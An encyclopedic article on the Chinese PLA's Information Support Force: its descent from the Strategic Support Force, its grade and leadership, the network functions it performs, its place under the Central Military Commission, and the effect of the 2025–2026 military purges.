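# The PLA Information Support Force

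## How the force came out of the Strategic Support Force

The Information Support Force (ISF) is the arm of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) that builds, runs and protects the networks the whole military shares. The PLA belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and is in effect the country's armed forces. Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and chairs the PLA's high command, the Central Military Commission (CMC), presented the ISF with its flag at its founding ceremony in Beijing on 19 April 2024. *Xi presents flag to PLA's information support force* (2024), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports the decisions to put the ISF directly under the CMC and to end the official designation of the Strategic Support Force (SSF). The SSF had held most of the PLA's space, cyber and electronic warfare units since the end of 2015. Xi described the new force as a pillar of the "network information system",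 the PLA's term for the linked networks, data and command software on which joint operations are to run.

Defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian set out the military's new structure the same day. CGTN's *China calls Information Support Force 'brand-new strategic arm' of PLA* (2024) reported that it has four services and four arms. The services are the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force. The arms, in the order of the announcement, are the Aerospace Force, Cyberspace Force, ISF and Joint Logistic Support Force. The PLA keeps to a fairly strict protocol order in such lists, and Mulvaney's *The PLA’s New Information Support Force* (2024) infers from it that the Aerospace Force is the senior arm, which would put the ISF third. Yet the ceremony was for the ISF, and *PLA UPDATE* (2024), a newsletter from the American research organization CNA, noted that China's public messaging dealt mainly with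 that force. The likely reason is that only the ISF was officially new. The defence ministry announced only a change in who leads and manages the space and cyber forces. The structure was still in place in September 2025, when the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PLA’s New-Quality Forces* described that month's military parade in Beijing.

### Theater commands, arms and grades

The ISF fits into a structure that dates from the reforms of 2015 and 2016. Until then, four general departments inherited from the Cold War had run much of the PLA's central business. Xi replaced them with smaller departments inside the CMC, including the Joint Staff Department, which plans and coordinates joint operations for the whole PLA. He also set up five theater commands, regional joint headquarters that would direct combat. The Eastern Theater Command is responsible for operations across the Taiwan Strait.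 The service headquarters left the operational chain of command but continued to man, train and equip forces (Wuthnow, *A New Step in China's Military Reform*, 2025).

The PLA's slogan for this division of labour is that the CMC leads, theaters fight, and services build. The slogan does not mention the arms. In China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), John Costello and Joe McReynolds suggest that it now needs a further clause saying that the arms support. Each arm keeps one kind of specialized capability at the national level and supplies it to the theaters and services.

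Grade determines who can direct whom. A grade is the level of an organization or post in the hierarchy, whereas a rank is an officer's title, such as general. Ni and Gill (2019) explain in *The People's Liberation Army Strategic Support Force* that grade determines seniority and that each grade generally admits two ranks, so a theater-grade post can go to a general or a lieutenant general. The grades relevant to the ISF are, from highest to lowest, theater, deputy theater, corps and deputy corps. The services and the theater commands hold theater grade, and the arms hold deputy theater grade.

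The SSF's staff department was nominally in charge of operations, but it had the same grade as the two large departments that commanded the space and cyber forces. Ni and Gill concluded that those two departments probably bypassed it and reported directly to SSF headquarters. Costello and McReynolds argued in China Brief that the arrangement limited the staff department's operational control over the SSF's main forces.

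### What the SSF gathered, and what came later

The SSF was created on 31 December 2015 to bring scattered information warfare units into one organization. Most of these units came from the General Staff Department and the General Armaments Department, two of the old general departments. The SSF lasted a little more than eight years, according to *China dissolves Strategic Support Force, focused on cyber and space* (Arthur, 2024).

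*A Disturbance in the Force* (Dahm, 2024) gives the fullest account of which PLA organizations moved into the SSF. The Network Systems Department absorbed the General Staff's Third Department, which had handled electronic intelligence and cyber reconnaissance, its Fourth Department, which had handled electronic warfare and cyber attack, and some intelligence elements of its Second Department. It reportedly also received the 311 Base, a unit for psychological operations against Taiwan. The Space Systems Department took over the space organizations of the General Armaments Department. It was responsible for launches, satellite tracking and control, the PLA's communications and reconnaissance satellites, and some counter-space weapons. Both departments had deputy theater grade, while the SSF itself had theater grade, the same as the services and the theater commands.

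In its first years the SSF had space, cyber and electronic warfare units but not the joint communications organization, which ran the networks linking the PLA's joint headquarters. Before the reforms, the General Staff's Informatization Department was responsible for information systems, communications and command networks, according to *China's New Info Warriors* (Wuthnow 2024). When the General Staff Department was dissolved, that work went to the new Joint Staff Department, where an organization known as both the Information Support Base and the Information Assurance Base carried it on.

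In a second round of reforms between 2017 and 2019, the base moved from the Joint Staff Department to the SSF and became the Information Communication Base. PLA sources call these reforms "below the neck" because they reached into the services and theaters, whereas the earlier round had dealt with the top of the organization. The base had its headquarters in southwest Beijing, bore the unit number 61001 and commanded communication brigades around the country that supported the theater commands. According to Wuthnow, it also managed the joint communications networks, including fiber-optic cables, and provided cyber defence.

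"Base" here means a level of command, not a place. Such PLA bases normally have corps or deputy corps grade, so Dahm infers that the Information Communication Base was probably a corps-grade organization, directly under SSF command but junior to the space and cyber departments. Wuthnow likewise writes only that the ISF's predecessor was "likely a grade lower" than the ISF. The 2024 promotion is therefore a good inference from PLA conventions, but no published Chinese order confirms it.

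The units' names are also confusing. At the parade for the PLA's 90th anniversary in 2017, the SSF showed an "information support team", seven years before a force of that name existed. In the 2020s, recruitment notices aimed at students of elite universities advertised an "information technology force" within the SSF, with network support and information security as its main tasks. Costello and McReynolds in China Brief think the transferred communications units had become this force, and describe it as a quasi "third branch" of the SSF, largely separate from the space and cyber branches. Dahm uses the name Information Communication Base up to 2024, and notes further confusion because PLA media mention several "information communication bases" in remote places and the services have their own information communication brigades. The accounts agree that the ISF descends from the General Staff's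 communications department, through the Joint Staff Department and the SSF, but they do not establish which unit had which name in which year.

### What changed in April 2024

The reorganization removed the SSF's headquarters and placed its three parts separately under the CMC. The Space Systems Department became the Aerospace Force and the Network Systems Department became the Cyberspace Force, and both kept their existing grade. The US Department of Defense had already used those two names in its 2023 report on Chinese military power. The Information Communication Base became the ISF and rose to deputy theater grade, the same grade as the other two.

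| | Before the 2015 reforms | In the SSF, until 19 April 2024 | Since 19 April 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | Mainly the General Armaments Department | Space Systems Department (deputy theater grade) | Aerospace Force (deputy theater grade) |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | Third and Fourth Departments of the General Staff | Network Systems Department (deputy theater grade) | Cyberspace Force (deputy theater grade) |
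| Joint communications | Informatization Department of the General Staff | Information Communication Base (probably corps grade), from the Joint Staff Department in 2017–2019 | Information Support Force (deputy theater grade) |
| Headquarters over all of these | General Staff and General Armaments Departments, separately | SSF headquarters (theater grade) | None below the CMC |

The arms' present grades also come from outside analysts. Xinhua and CGTN did not mention a grade when they reported the announcement. Soon afterwards, Mulvaney wrote that all four arms appeared to be at the deputy theater level, and later work treats this as established.

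It is less clear whether the communication brigades in the theaters rose in level along with their parent. Dahm left the question open in April 2024. Chen, Wu and Liu (2025), in *The Focus and Impact of the Restructuring of the “Information Support Force”*, an article in a Taiwanese military journal, say that the brigades went from division or deputy division grade to corps or deputy corps grade. However, they describe this comparison as their own compilation and cite no Chinese document for it.

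The ISF inherited the communications part of the SSF, which had been responsible for all of the PLA's space and information-related capabilities. It took over the base, very probably with its brigades and duties, but no space or cyber department. It also stands a grade lower than the SSF did. Dahm states that the ISF "did not replace the SSF", although news coverage tended to present it as the replacement and Arthur's report opens by saying that China had "disbanded and replaced" the older force. In the wider sense the SSF has no successor, because no headquarters below the CMC now commands space, cyber and communications units together. Wu Qian called the ISF "brand-new" and said in the same statement that it came about "through restructuring". This fits the view that the arm and its status were new but most of its units already existed.

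It is unclear whether the ISF inherited the management of the PLA's communication satellites. Ni and Gill record that the station managing the PLA's satellite communications had moved from the old Informatization Department to the SSF's space department, which would make it part of the Aerospace Force today. Costello and McReynolds, writing in China Brief, nevertheless list managing communication satellites among the ISF's likely tasks. Wuthnow considers this possible but unconfirmed.

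Dahm estimates that the SSF may have had between 200,000 and 250,000 people before its dissolution, or about 10 to 12 percent of a PLA of about two million. This estimate covers the whole SSF, and the ISF received only one of its three parts. The estimate is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues give the SSF only about 140,300 people, or 7 percent of the PLA, based on a 2017 source that predates much of the second round of reforms.

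### The first commander and the first commissar

Both of the ISF's first leaders had held top posts in the SSF, but the SSF's commander, General Ju Qiansheng, did not move to the new force. Mulvaney noted that he was absent from the flag ceremony, amid rumours of a corruption investigation.

Lieutenant General Bi Yi took command of the new force. Born in Liaoning province in 1965, Bi had spent much of his career in the ground forces of China's northeast, where he headed training work for the Shenyang Military Region, served as chief of staff of the 40th Group Army and by 2017 was deputy commander of the 78th. He commanded the Hunan Military District from 2018 and became a deputy head of the CMC's Training and Administration Department in 2021. He joined the SSF as a deputy commander in July 2023, nine months before it ceased to exist. None of his known earlier posts was in communications,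 space or cyber operations. Wuthnow sees the CMC department job as his main qualification, because the department sets the requirements for joint training and Bi would have learned there what joint exercises need from information systems. The new post was probably a lateral move in grade. Ni and Gill listed the SSF's deputy commanders at deputy theater grade in 2019, the same grade as the force Bi now led.

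General Li Wei became the force's political commissar, the Party representative who leads a PLA unit jointly with its commander. Li was born in 1960 and had spent most of his career as a political officer in the northwest, first in the Lanzhou Military Region and then in Xinjiang. Wuthnow places him in the Nanjing Military Region, which was responsible for Taiwan, but this looks like a mistake for Nanjiang, the southern Xinjiang military district where Li became commissar in 2010. Li became a general in December 2020 and took over as political commissar of the SSF that month, so he had spent more than three years in the organization, compared with nine months for Bi. The Party expelled Li in October 2026.

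Li also outranked his commander, Bi. The SSF had a similar arrangement in 2019, when its commissar was a general and its commander a lieutenant general, but those two men held the same grade. Li kept the theater grade of his old post even though the ISF was one level lower, so he was above Bi in both rank and grade. Wuthnow expected this to help when the ISF had to lobby for resources. It was Li who answered Xi at the ceremony, pledging the force's obedience to the Party and the CMC, according to Chinascope's summary of a Taiwanese news agency's report.

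## The network information system: what the force builds, runs and defends

The network information system that Xi entrusted to the ISF in 2024 was already established in PLA doctrine. The *Science of Military Strategy*, which the PLA uses to teach doctrine, stated in 2017 that joint operations "based on network information systems" had become the basic form of operations. In his report to the Party Congress later that year, Xi told the PLA to increase its joint combat capabilities on this basis, and he repeated the goal in his report to the 2022 congress. Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of the CMC, then called such systems the "basic support" for joint operations. Wuthnow, who traces the phrase through these texts, concludes that earlier reforms had apparently fallen short. He cites a PLA senior colonel who expected the new force to deal with incompatible software and hardware and poor information-sharing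 between units.

The Chinese term is *wangluo xinxi tixi*. A *tixi* is a set of systems that work together as one, which Western militaries call a system of systems, so a radio network or a piece of command software is only a component. Xinhua's English accounts of Xi's two 2024 speeches to the force do not list the components. The nearest thing to a list is Wuthnow's description of a related doctrinal term, the "information support system", which consists of communications networks, navigation and position data (including data from China's Beidou satellites), and protective measures such as encryption.

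In April 2024, Xi called the ISF a "key pillar" in coordinating the construction and application of the network information system. The word "coordinating" suggests that other organizations also build and use parts of it. In state television's version of the address, which Bishop (2024) quotes in translation in *PLA's new Information Support Force*, Xi told the force to keep information links running smoothly, integrate information resources, strengthen information protection and support operations precisely and efficiently.

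Xi inspected the force on 4 December 2024, during its first Party congress. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses building strong, modernized information support force* (2024), he called for "leapfrog development" of the network information system, new modes of command and a strong emphasis on network security. The Chinese text, which Hunan Daily (2024) printed on its front page, also includes the statement that the ISF is "first of all a combat force", which the English account omits. The statement was aimed at the many troops who still thought of themselves as technicians who kept communications running.

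### War as a contest between systems

PLA doctrine treats modern war as a confrontation between systems. A missile unit, for example, needs a sensor to find the target, a network to carry the data, a commander to decide and another link to carry the order. If an enemy breaks one of those links, the missiles may be useless even if they are undamaged. This is the basis of what PLA writers call "system destruction warfare", in which the side that can keep its own systems working while destroying the enemy's is most likely to win.

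The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes the PLA's core operational concept, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, as relying on an integrated network of command, communications and reconnaissance systems. Joint forces would use that network to find and attack weak points in the American operational system. The Pentagon judges that this architecture "largely defines the scope and limits of PLA operational reach". By the PLA's own reasoning, its network would be one of an enemy's first targets, and the ISF has to keep it working.

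Wuthnow speculates that Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Chinese leaders more aware of this vulnerability. He cites a Chinese defence-industry article which argued that Russia could not achieve information dominance because it had left Ukraine's civilian communications standing for its own forces to use. Poor communications also forced Russian generals to work near the front, where they became targets. PLA Daily was still drawing lessons from the war in November 2026. Its article *The Intelligentized Battlefield Forces a “Resilient Remaking” of the Network Information System* (2026) cites media reports that Russian drones had located Ukraine's Starlink satellite terminals by their heat, so that attack drones and artillery could destroy them. Ukrainian units kept their command links open over a tactical network on the ground. The practical lesson is to have several independent routes for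 the same message, even where one is faster than the rest.

The network is also supposed to save commanders time. The senior colonel whom Wuthnow quotes wrote that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent thinking about operations. He hoped an integrated command network would reverse those shares.

### The force's functions and the evidence for them

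Official statements describe the ISF's mission broadly but give little detail about its daily tasks. The Pentagon says only that the force oversees the PLA's network information systems and provides communications support to the whole military. In 2024, outside analysts inferred those tasks from the duties of predecessor units. PLA Daily has since published reports from inside the force that do not name the units but directly support several of those inferences.

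The best example is the fiber-optic network. Dahm inferred in April 2024 that the ISF maintained and repaired the National Defense Communication Network, which runs on the PLA's own fiber-optic cables. The Pentagon describes dedicated military cable running across the mainland and out to China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. Zhao and Song (2026), in *Information Support Force Unit Uses Technology to Improve Fiber-Optic Cable Maintenance*, report on one ISF unit that looks after several hundred kilometers of defense cable. Its soldiers used to walk the route and find faults section by section. They now have a monitoring system that compares ground vibrations with more than a thousand stored patterns. After one alarm, a repair team found civilian workers digging near a cable marker. The team then tested the system there, and it gave a warning when a pickaxe struck the ground but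 not when a vehicle passed.

Costello and McReynolds expected the force to handle weather, mapping, navigation and the electromagnetic spectrum as well, and they were right about weather. China Military Online's *Information Support Force Unit Develops a Weather Risk System for Front-Line Training* (2026) describes an ISF team that prepared separate forecasts for dozens of exercise sites in mountains and river valleys, where general civilian forecasts were too coarse. The team matched each forecast to the planned activity, so that a unit camped on low ground would know when to move its equipment. The team's unit reports that the error in predicting where heavy rain would fall was about 30 percent smaller than before.

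The ISF does at least some of the PLA's mapping. *Forging a Reliable and Efficient "Digital and Intelligent New Army"* (Liu, Zou and Wang, 2026) reports that troops had complained of out-of-date information about features on the ground. One unit had to stop during a long move and replan its route because it had no accurate terrain data. An ISF base responded with unmanned surveying and began building a database of physical features.

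The evidence on spectrum management is only partial. *From “Passive Storage” to “Active Empowerment”* (Pan and Dai, 2026) describes an ISF team that helped a combat unit whose communications kept failing in bad weather. The team adapted a communications module to calculate the best frequency for the unit's area and task. Choosing a frequency for one user is a much smaller job than allocating the spectrum among all the forces in a theater, which is what Costello and McReynolds had in mind. Pan and Dai also report that the unit used to answer requests for data by sending everything it had, leaving commanders to pick out what was useful. It now prepares smaller packages for each user, including sea-weather charts for a naval formation.

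Other functions are still known mainly by inference. Dahm thought the ISF probably had overall responsibility for the integrated command platform, the PLA's shared computer architecture for command. He was less sure about network defence and wrote that the force "may" coordinate it through a body called the Network Security and Defense Center. Xi's instructions later in 2024 make the defensive mission fairly certain, but they do not name the body that carries it out.

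| Function | Official statements and PLA Daily | Outside analysts | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared communications networks | Xi's 2024 speeches; several unit reports | Pentagon, Wuthnow and Dahm agree | Strong |
| Defence fiber-optic cable | A unit maintains several hundred kilometers | Dahm inferred it from predecessor units | Strong |
| Weather support | Forecasts for exercises and ships | Costello and McReynolds expected it | Strong |
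| Mapping and terrain data | One base surveys and updates terrain features | Costello and McReynolds expected it | Good, but from one base |
| Network defence | Xi's orders to protect information | Wuthnow and Dahm assess it | Good for the mission, weak for how it works |
| Spectrum management | A tool that selects frequencies for one unit | Costello and McReynolds expected it | Partial |
| Integrated command platform | No direct evidence | Dahm considers it probable | Inference |
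| Navigation services | No direct evidence | Costello and McReynolds expected them | Inference |
| Control of communications and navigation satellites | No direct evidence | Wuthnow considers it possible | Unconfirmed |

Satellites are at the bottom of the table because the ISF could use their signals without controlling them. It could distribute Beidou data to every unit in the PLA while another organization, most likely the Aerospace Force, operated the satellites.

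### The boundaries with other organizations

The Cyberspace Force does most of the offensive work in the information field. The Pentagon lists its responsibilities as cyber warfare, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, psychological operations and influence operations. Wuthnow similarly describes the ISF as responsible for network defence and the Cyberspace Force for offensive cyber and electronic warfare. But in April 2024 China's defence ministry described the Cyberspace Force in defensive terms, as a means of protecting the country's "cyber border" and countering intrusions. The two accounts may be consistent if the ISF protects the PLA's own networks and the Cyberspace Force has a wider national role, but no official text says so.

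Analysts have also disagreed about whether the ISF has an intelligence role. Bishop asked in April 2024 whether it would take on one like that of the old General Staff's Second Department. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) describes the force as a merger of intelligence and reconnaissance functions from the SSF, while The Strategist's *‘Four services and four arms’ lifts CCP control over information warfare* (2024) says its job is communications. The second view fits the evidence better, because the force descends from a communications organization and the Pentagon places technical reconnaissance in the Cyberspace Force. In the field, the two functions can be harder to separate. Liu and colleagues describe an exercise in which a special operations team in a forest needed information about the weather and the enemy. ISF staff at a command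 post sent up a drone, had the results plotted on a map and passed the information forward within minutes.

It is also unclear where the ISF's authority ends and that of the Joint Staff Department begins. The department's information and communications bureau descends from the same part of the old General Staff as the ISF. Sugiura (2024), in *Reorganization of the PLA Accompanying the Creation of the Information Support Force*, could not determine whether the new force had absorbed all or part of this bureau. If the bureau survives as a separate body, it may still set communications policy for networks that the ISF runs.

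The services and other users have their own equipment and data, and some have been reluctant to share them. When the base that Liu and colleagues visited began connecting users to a shared cloud platform, one unit delayed because it feared that a changed network interface would make its systems incompatible. The head of another asked why the ISF was taking over "our resources". The base won some of them over by solving their technical problems, which suggests that its formal authority was not always enough.

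The closest American counterpart is the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides information technology and communications to the US military's combatant commands and services. Wuthnow finds the two similar in network management and spectrum allocation, but he likens the ISF's network defence to the work of US Cyber Command. Several other parts of the Defense Department also handle functions that the ISF brings together.

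ISF soldiers move with combat units in the field. *Information Support Force Unit Builds Portable Network Terminals for Mobile Operations* (Ma, Jia and Song, 2026) is an eyewitness account of a staff officer and two soldiers supporting an Air Force firing unit in the Gobi desert. They took portable terminals weighing less than three kilograms from their packs, put up the antennas and connected the unit's command equipment, so that air-situation data and firing orders reached each position. Previously, ISF teams had to lay new cable whenever the guns or launchers moved. In one exercise, the firing unit was connected by the new terminals, and by the time a cable team arrived it had finished its simulated strike and was preparing to leave. The ISF unit still uses cable at fixed positions, where reliability and resistance to jamming matter more than speed.

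According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's 2025 report judges that the 2024 restructuring left China's information and cyber forces with organizational and integration problems, which would probably limit China's use of cyber and other non-kinetic capabilities in a war.

### A unit in the Karakoram

*“Paving Roads and Building Bridges” in the Digital Cloud* (Zhang, Wang and Li, PLA Daily, October 2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of the ISF at work. It describes a unit in the Karakoram, the high mountain range on China's western border, that runs a chain of communications stations and the centers that monitor them.

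Early in its transition to the new structure, the unit took part in an exercise, and the directors ruled that it had failed. Several stations had earned top marks when examiners tested each skill separately. When the stations had to work together, one lost its link and the operators at the next did not know. Another had an equipment alarm while a fourth was still waiting for instructions. Data that the command post had requested passed between nodes without reaching it. One link was down for more than 20 minutes before anybody noticed.

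Each station had been responsible for its own equipment, and nobody was watching the whole route. The engineer Ji Minghui recalled a similar problem from his first days at a center's main duty desk. When a link a hundred kilometers away failed, he telephoned the stations and told each to check its own equipment. A soldier at one of them asked why the center, which could see the whole network, was not directing the search.

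The unit upgraded its hardware so that traffic would switch automatically to another path when a line failed. It also introduced a platform that managed different types of equipment in one system. Previously, each type had its own system, and these systems did not communicate. During a later night exercise, an important user's main link failed and the backup also had problems. Ji ordered a route around the fault. The platform then planned the path, assigned the circuits and configured the equipment, and the users at the far end noticed no interruption.

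A person therefore still made the decision in this case, and the software carried it out. In another exercise, simulated enemy fire cut a link, and Ji worked out the detour himself and directed three stations to switch together. Automation has made recovery faster, but the unit still depends on an operator who knows the network well.

PLA Daily is the military's own newspaper, and its reporters usually tell such stories in the same order: a past failure, a lesson drawn from Xi's instructions, a remedy and then success. The failure is the more believable part, since the paper has little reason to invent a lost exercise, although an embarrassing start does make the improvement look larger. The report is good evidence that the ISF runs this kind of network and that poor coordination between stations was a real problem, but weak evidence of how well the repaired network would survive a war. The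 reporters do not identify the unit or date the failed exercise, no outsider checked the results, and the PLA's own exercise staff carried out the attacks.

The same caution applies to the unit's most striking success, a link of several thousand kilometers for an Air Force unit that wanted to carry out a task by remote control. Such a request previously needed several levels of approval. It could take dozens of telephone calls and several days of paperwork, with no guarantee of a working link. This time an ISF staff officer, An Zhiji, sent the request directly to a higher center. The center issued one order, the stations along the route connected their sections at the same time, and the link was ready in less than half a day.

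Elsewhere in the report, the unit says that arranging a link across regions takes a few minutes, from the user's request to the configuration of the stations. That is much less than half a day, so the figure probably describes routine connections over existing routes. In the Air Force case, the shorter chain of approval also saved at least as much time as the new equipment did.

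## Direct subordination to the Central Military Commission

Until the reorganization of April 2024, the theater commands and the SSF both held theater grade, so neither could direct the other and only the CMC could settle a disagreement between them. The ISF, like the other three arms, now ranks one level below the theaters and reports directly to the CMC. Wuthnow considers this an improvement because the SSF's equal grade had made coordination harder, and such a senior headquarters could have had its own views on where its units should go.

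The ISF's lower grade does not put it under a theater's command. The commander of the Eastern Theater is senior to the ISF's commander but cannot order an ISF brigade to move unless the CMC has assigned that brigade to the theater. Because all four arms have the same grade, a theater could use one procedure to request cyber units, network teams or medical supplies, and the arms could hand over units under the same rules. Wuthnow expected the PLA's joint doctrine, which the CMC began to overhaul in late 2020, to set those rules, and large exercises to test them over several years. The rules are not public, so any account of how they would work in a war is partly inference.

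### How a theater commander would get ISF support

In a crisis over Taiwan, the Eastern Theater would begin with considerable ISF support. The force's communication brigades already serve the theaters, and its staff work directly with other units in peacetime. Liu and colleagues describe an ISF engineer who sailed on a Navy warship and found that one system took several minutes to update its combat data because the data passed through too many nodes. He cut the loading time by more than half. Zhang and colleagues describe an ISF support center that learned an Army regiment was training above 4,000 meters and went to ask what it needed from the network. Neither account includes a decision by the CMC. The long-distance link for an Air Force unit also required only one order from a higher ISF center.

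A large operation would need more than this, such as extra communication brigades, mobile teams and specialists in network defence. The ISF holds these at the national level, and the theater commander would have to request them. The theater's staff would work out what the plan required beyond the units the theater already had. The request would go to the Joint Staff Department and the CMC's Joint Operations Command Center, the national command post. They would weigh it against the needs of the other theaters and, if it was large enough, refer it to the CMC. Once the CMC gave the order, the ISF would release the units and the theater would direct them for the length of the operation.

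Wuthnow's analysis supports the middle of this sequence. He thinks the Joint Staff Department and the command center would probably match national forces to theater needs, because both are above the theaters and the arms. The other steps are inferences from the PLA's division of labour.

Networks are also harder to assign to a single theater than supply units. A truck company sent to the Eastern Theater can work for that theater alone, but a fiber-optic route through eastern China may also carry traffic for Beijing, the Rocket Force and other theaters. Even with extra brigades under its direction, the theater would depend on a national network that the ISF runs for all users. If enemy attacks reduced the network's capacity, somebody would have to decide which messages to send first. The Joint Staff Department is the obvious candidate, but no published rule gives it that role.

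### The comparison with American functional commands

In China Brief, Costello and McReynolds liken the four arms to US functional combatant commands, such as Transportation Command, which provide one kind of capability wherever it is needed. The PLA's theaters resemble US geographic commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command, which each direct operations in one region. Wuthnow finds the analogy good but adds that such a system also needs a body to align national forces with regional needs. The US Joint Staff does this, and China's Joint Staff Department would probably do the same.

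The arms resemble American functional commands more in purpose than in authority. American functional commands have the same standing as the geographic ones, and four-star officers lead both. The SSF was similarly equal to the theaters, so in this respect it was closer to the American model than the ISF is. American combatant commands also draw their troops from the services, which recruit and train them, whereas the ISF both trains its own units and supplies them to others.

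The US Joint Staff advises and coordinates but has no command authority of its own. Wuthnow describes China's Joint Staff Department as the PLA's highest-level joint command, so the Chinese system depends more on its joint staff than the US system does.

### Why Xi removed the SSF headquarters

The PLA gave no reason for dissolving the SSF. Costello and McReynolds raise the possibility that it was never meant to last, and was instead an incubator for young space and cyber forces, which could manage themselves after eight years. This would explain why both came out of the reorganization intact. Wuthnow objects that the PLA had never before set up a major headquarters as a temporary arrangement, and that Xi's remarks at the SSF's founding suggested he hoped it would thrive in the long term. He also asks why the Joint Logistic Support Force, created in 2016, needed no incubator. This is his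 weakest objection, because military logistics is much older and better understood than cyber warfare.

Costello and McReynolds also suggest that corruption hastened the SSF's end. Li Shangfu, whom Xi dismissed as defence minister in 2023, had been a deputy commander of the SSF in 2016 and 2017. The SSF's last commander, Ju Qiansheng, disappeared from public view in mid-2023 amid rumours of graft. Wuthnow replied in April 2025 that Li's offences came from his time as head of the PLA's Equipment Development Department. He added that Ju had reappeared, that the authorities had neither charged him nor removed him from the PLA, and that Xi had not abolished the Rocket Force despite its serious corruption.

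The argument from Ju's case is now weaker. In *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) analysed the careers of senior officers for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. They found that only three of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to full general since 2020 had apparently escaped investigation. One had died, and Xi had promoted the other two in December 2025. Ju, who became a general in 2021, is not one of the three, which implies that he was investigated at some point. The count does not show whether he was cleared. No charge against him is publicly known, and he is not among the officers whose cases the Party's Central Committee reviewed in October 2026. His status is therefore too uncertain to support Wuthnow's argument.

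Wuthnow's point about the Rocket Force has become stronger. According to Lin and colleagues, the Party has now officially purged all four of the Rocket Force's past commanders, yet the force remains one of the four services. Corruption at the top of a force has therefore not been enough to make Xi dissolve it.

The fall of Li Wei, the ISF's first political commissar, adds very little support to the corruption explanation, even though he had held the same post in the SSF for more than three years. The Party accused him of serious violations of discipline and law without saying when or where he committed them. Xi also gave him a leading post in the ISF on the day the SSF ended, which would be strange if Li's conduct was a reason for ending it. And purges have become so common that a former SSF leader was likely to fall whatever the reason for the reorganization. The CSIS (2026) database of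 military purges covers 47 officers who were generals in 2022 or reached three-star positions later. By 20 February 2026, the Party had purged or potentially purged 41 of them, or 87 percent.

Wuthnow's own explanation is that the SSF had become a management layer that coordinated little. Its space and cyber forces kept the same people, missions and locations, and worked largely separately. The extra layer also made it harder for Xi and the CMC to see what was happening in sensitive programs. Wuthnow thinks it reasonable to speculate, as Costello and McReynolds do, that Xi blamed the SSF for the Chinese balloon the United States shot down in February 2023. The SSF's leaders may have failed to pass on vital information about the program.

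This explanation fits the reorganization, in which Xi removed the SSF headquarters and left the forces below it largely unchanged. But the CMC was still enlarging the SSF between 2017 and 2019, when it transferred the joint communications base, so PLA leaders seem to have found the headquarters useful then. Under PLA doctrine, the different kinds of information warfare should also work closely together, and the SSF was the only headquarters below the CMC that covered them all. Something must have changed the leadership's mind after 2019. The balloon is the only specific event that anyone has proposed, and its role is a guess.

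Dahm, writing a week after the announcement, thought that corruption, bureaucratic infighting and a wish for greater effectiveness may all have contributed. He also cited a January 2024 press report that the SSF's parts worked fairly independently of its staff, which suggested that the headquarters had become irrelevant. A mixture of causes is plausible, but Dahm does not say which mattered most, and his explanation is hard to disprove. He does not think the SSF was necessarily a failed experiment, whereas Wuthnow calls it the only military reform of the Xi era to be overturned. On present evidence, the weak management layer is the best explanation, and corruption may have affected the timing.

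### Supervision and scarce units

Removing the SSF solved one problem but left the CMC with three forces to supervise instead of one headquarters. Wuthnow doubts that Xi, a part-time CMC chairman, has the time or expertise to guide them. When Wuthnow wrote in 2025, the other CMC members had no high-tech background either, so he expected much to depend on the Joint Staff Department. Without good management from the center, the three forces could become smaller versions of the SSF, with leaders who still hesitate to report embarrassing news.

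His other main concern is competition for units. The PLA keeps ISF units at the national level because they are scarce and it may need them anywhere, including in a domestic emergency like the 2020 pandemic. PLA theorists also worry about "chain reaction warfare", in which a war in one theater sets off crises in others. A commander facing India could argue that his theater needs more network support because most of the PLA is busy near Taiwan. The Joint Staff Department would have to decide how much support to send to the Eastern Theater and how much to hold back. Central control makes it easier to move units between theaters, but gives each theater fewer chances to train with them in peacetime.

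The SSF also held its units centrally, so the allocation problem predates the ISF. But the PLA has lost a headquarters that could, at least on paper, have set priorities among space, cyber and communications units before a request reached the CMC. Wuthnow adds that the new structure is designed for crises in and near China. The PLA still has no joint command able to direct a major operation farther away.

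### The CMC after the purges

Wuthnow's 2025 criticisms assumed that the CMC was busy and short of technical knowledge. Six generals served on it with Xi when its term began in 2022. On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. The only general left was Zhang Shengmin, a political officer who had spent his career on discipline and personnel. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026), Wuthnow wrote that the CMC no longer functioned as an effective decision-making body.

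The Party promoted Zhang Shengmin to its Politburo on 29 October 2026. An Associated Press report published by ABC News that day, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), still described him as the only member of the Central Military Commission (CMC) besides Xi. No later appointment to the CMC is confirmed. The Party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, and a new Central Committee normally chooses a new CMC immediately afterwards.

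The purges also reached the Joint Staff Department, which would handle a theater's request. Lin and colleagues found that it had suffered more than any other part of the CMC's staff, losing its chief and four deputies. The Joint Operations Command Center lost two leaders.

| Post | Holder before the purges | Latest confirmed position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMC members besides Xi | Six generals | Zhang Shengmin only (October 2026) |
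| Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Liu Zhenli | No director (February 2026) |
| Eastern Theater commander | Lin Xiangyang | Yang Zhibin, appointed in December 2025 |
| ISF commander | Bi Yi | Bi still in post (February 2026) |
| ISF political commissar | Li Wei | Li expelled; no successor confirmed |

Xi has since begun to fill senior posts. Xinhua's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026) reported in July that he had promoted the commander of the Air Force and the CMC's head of discipline inspection. In August, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many other senior posts. The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) reported in November that insignia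 and seating at a meeting in Beijing had revealed new theater commanders.

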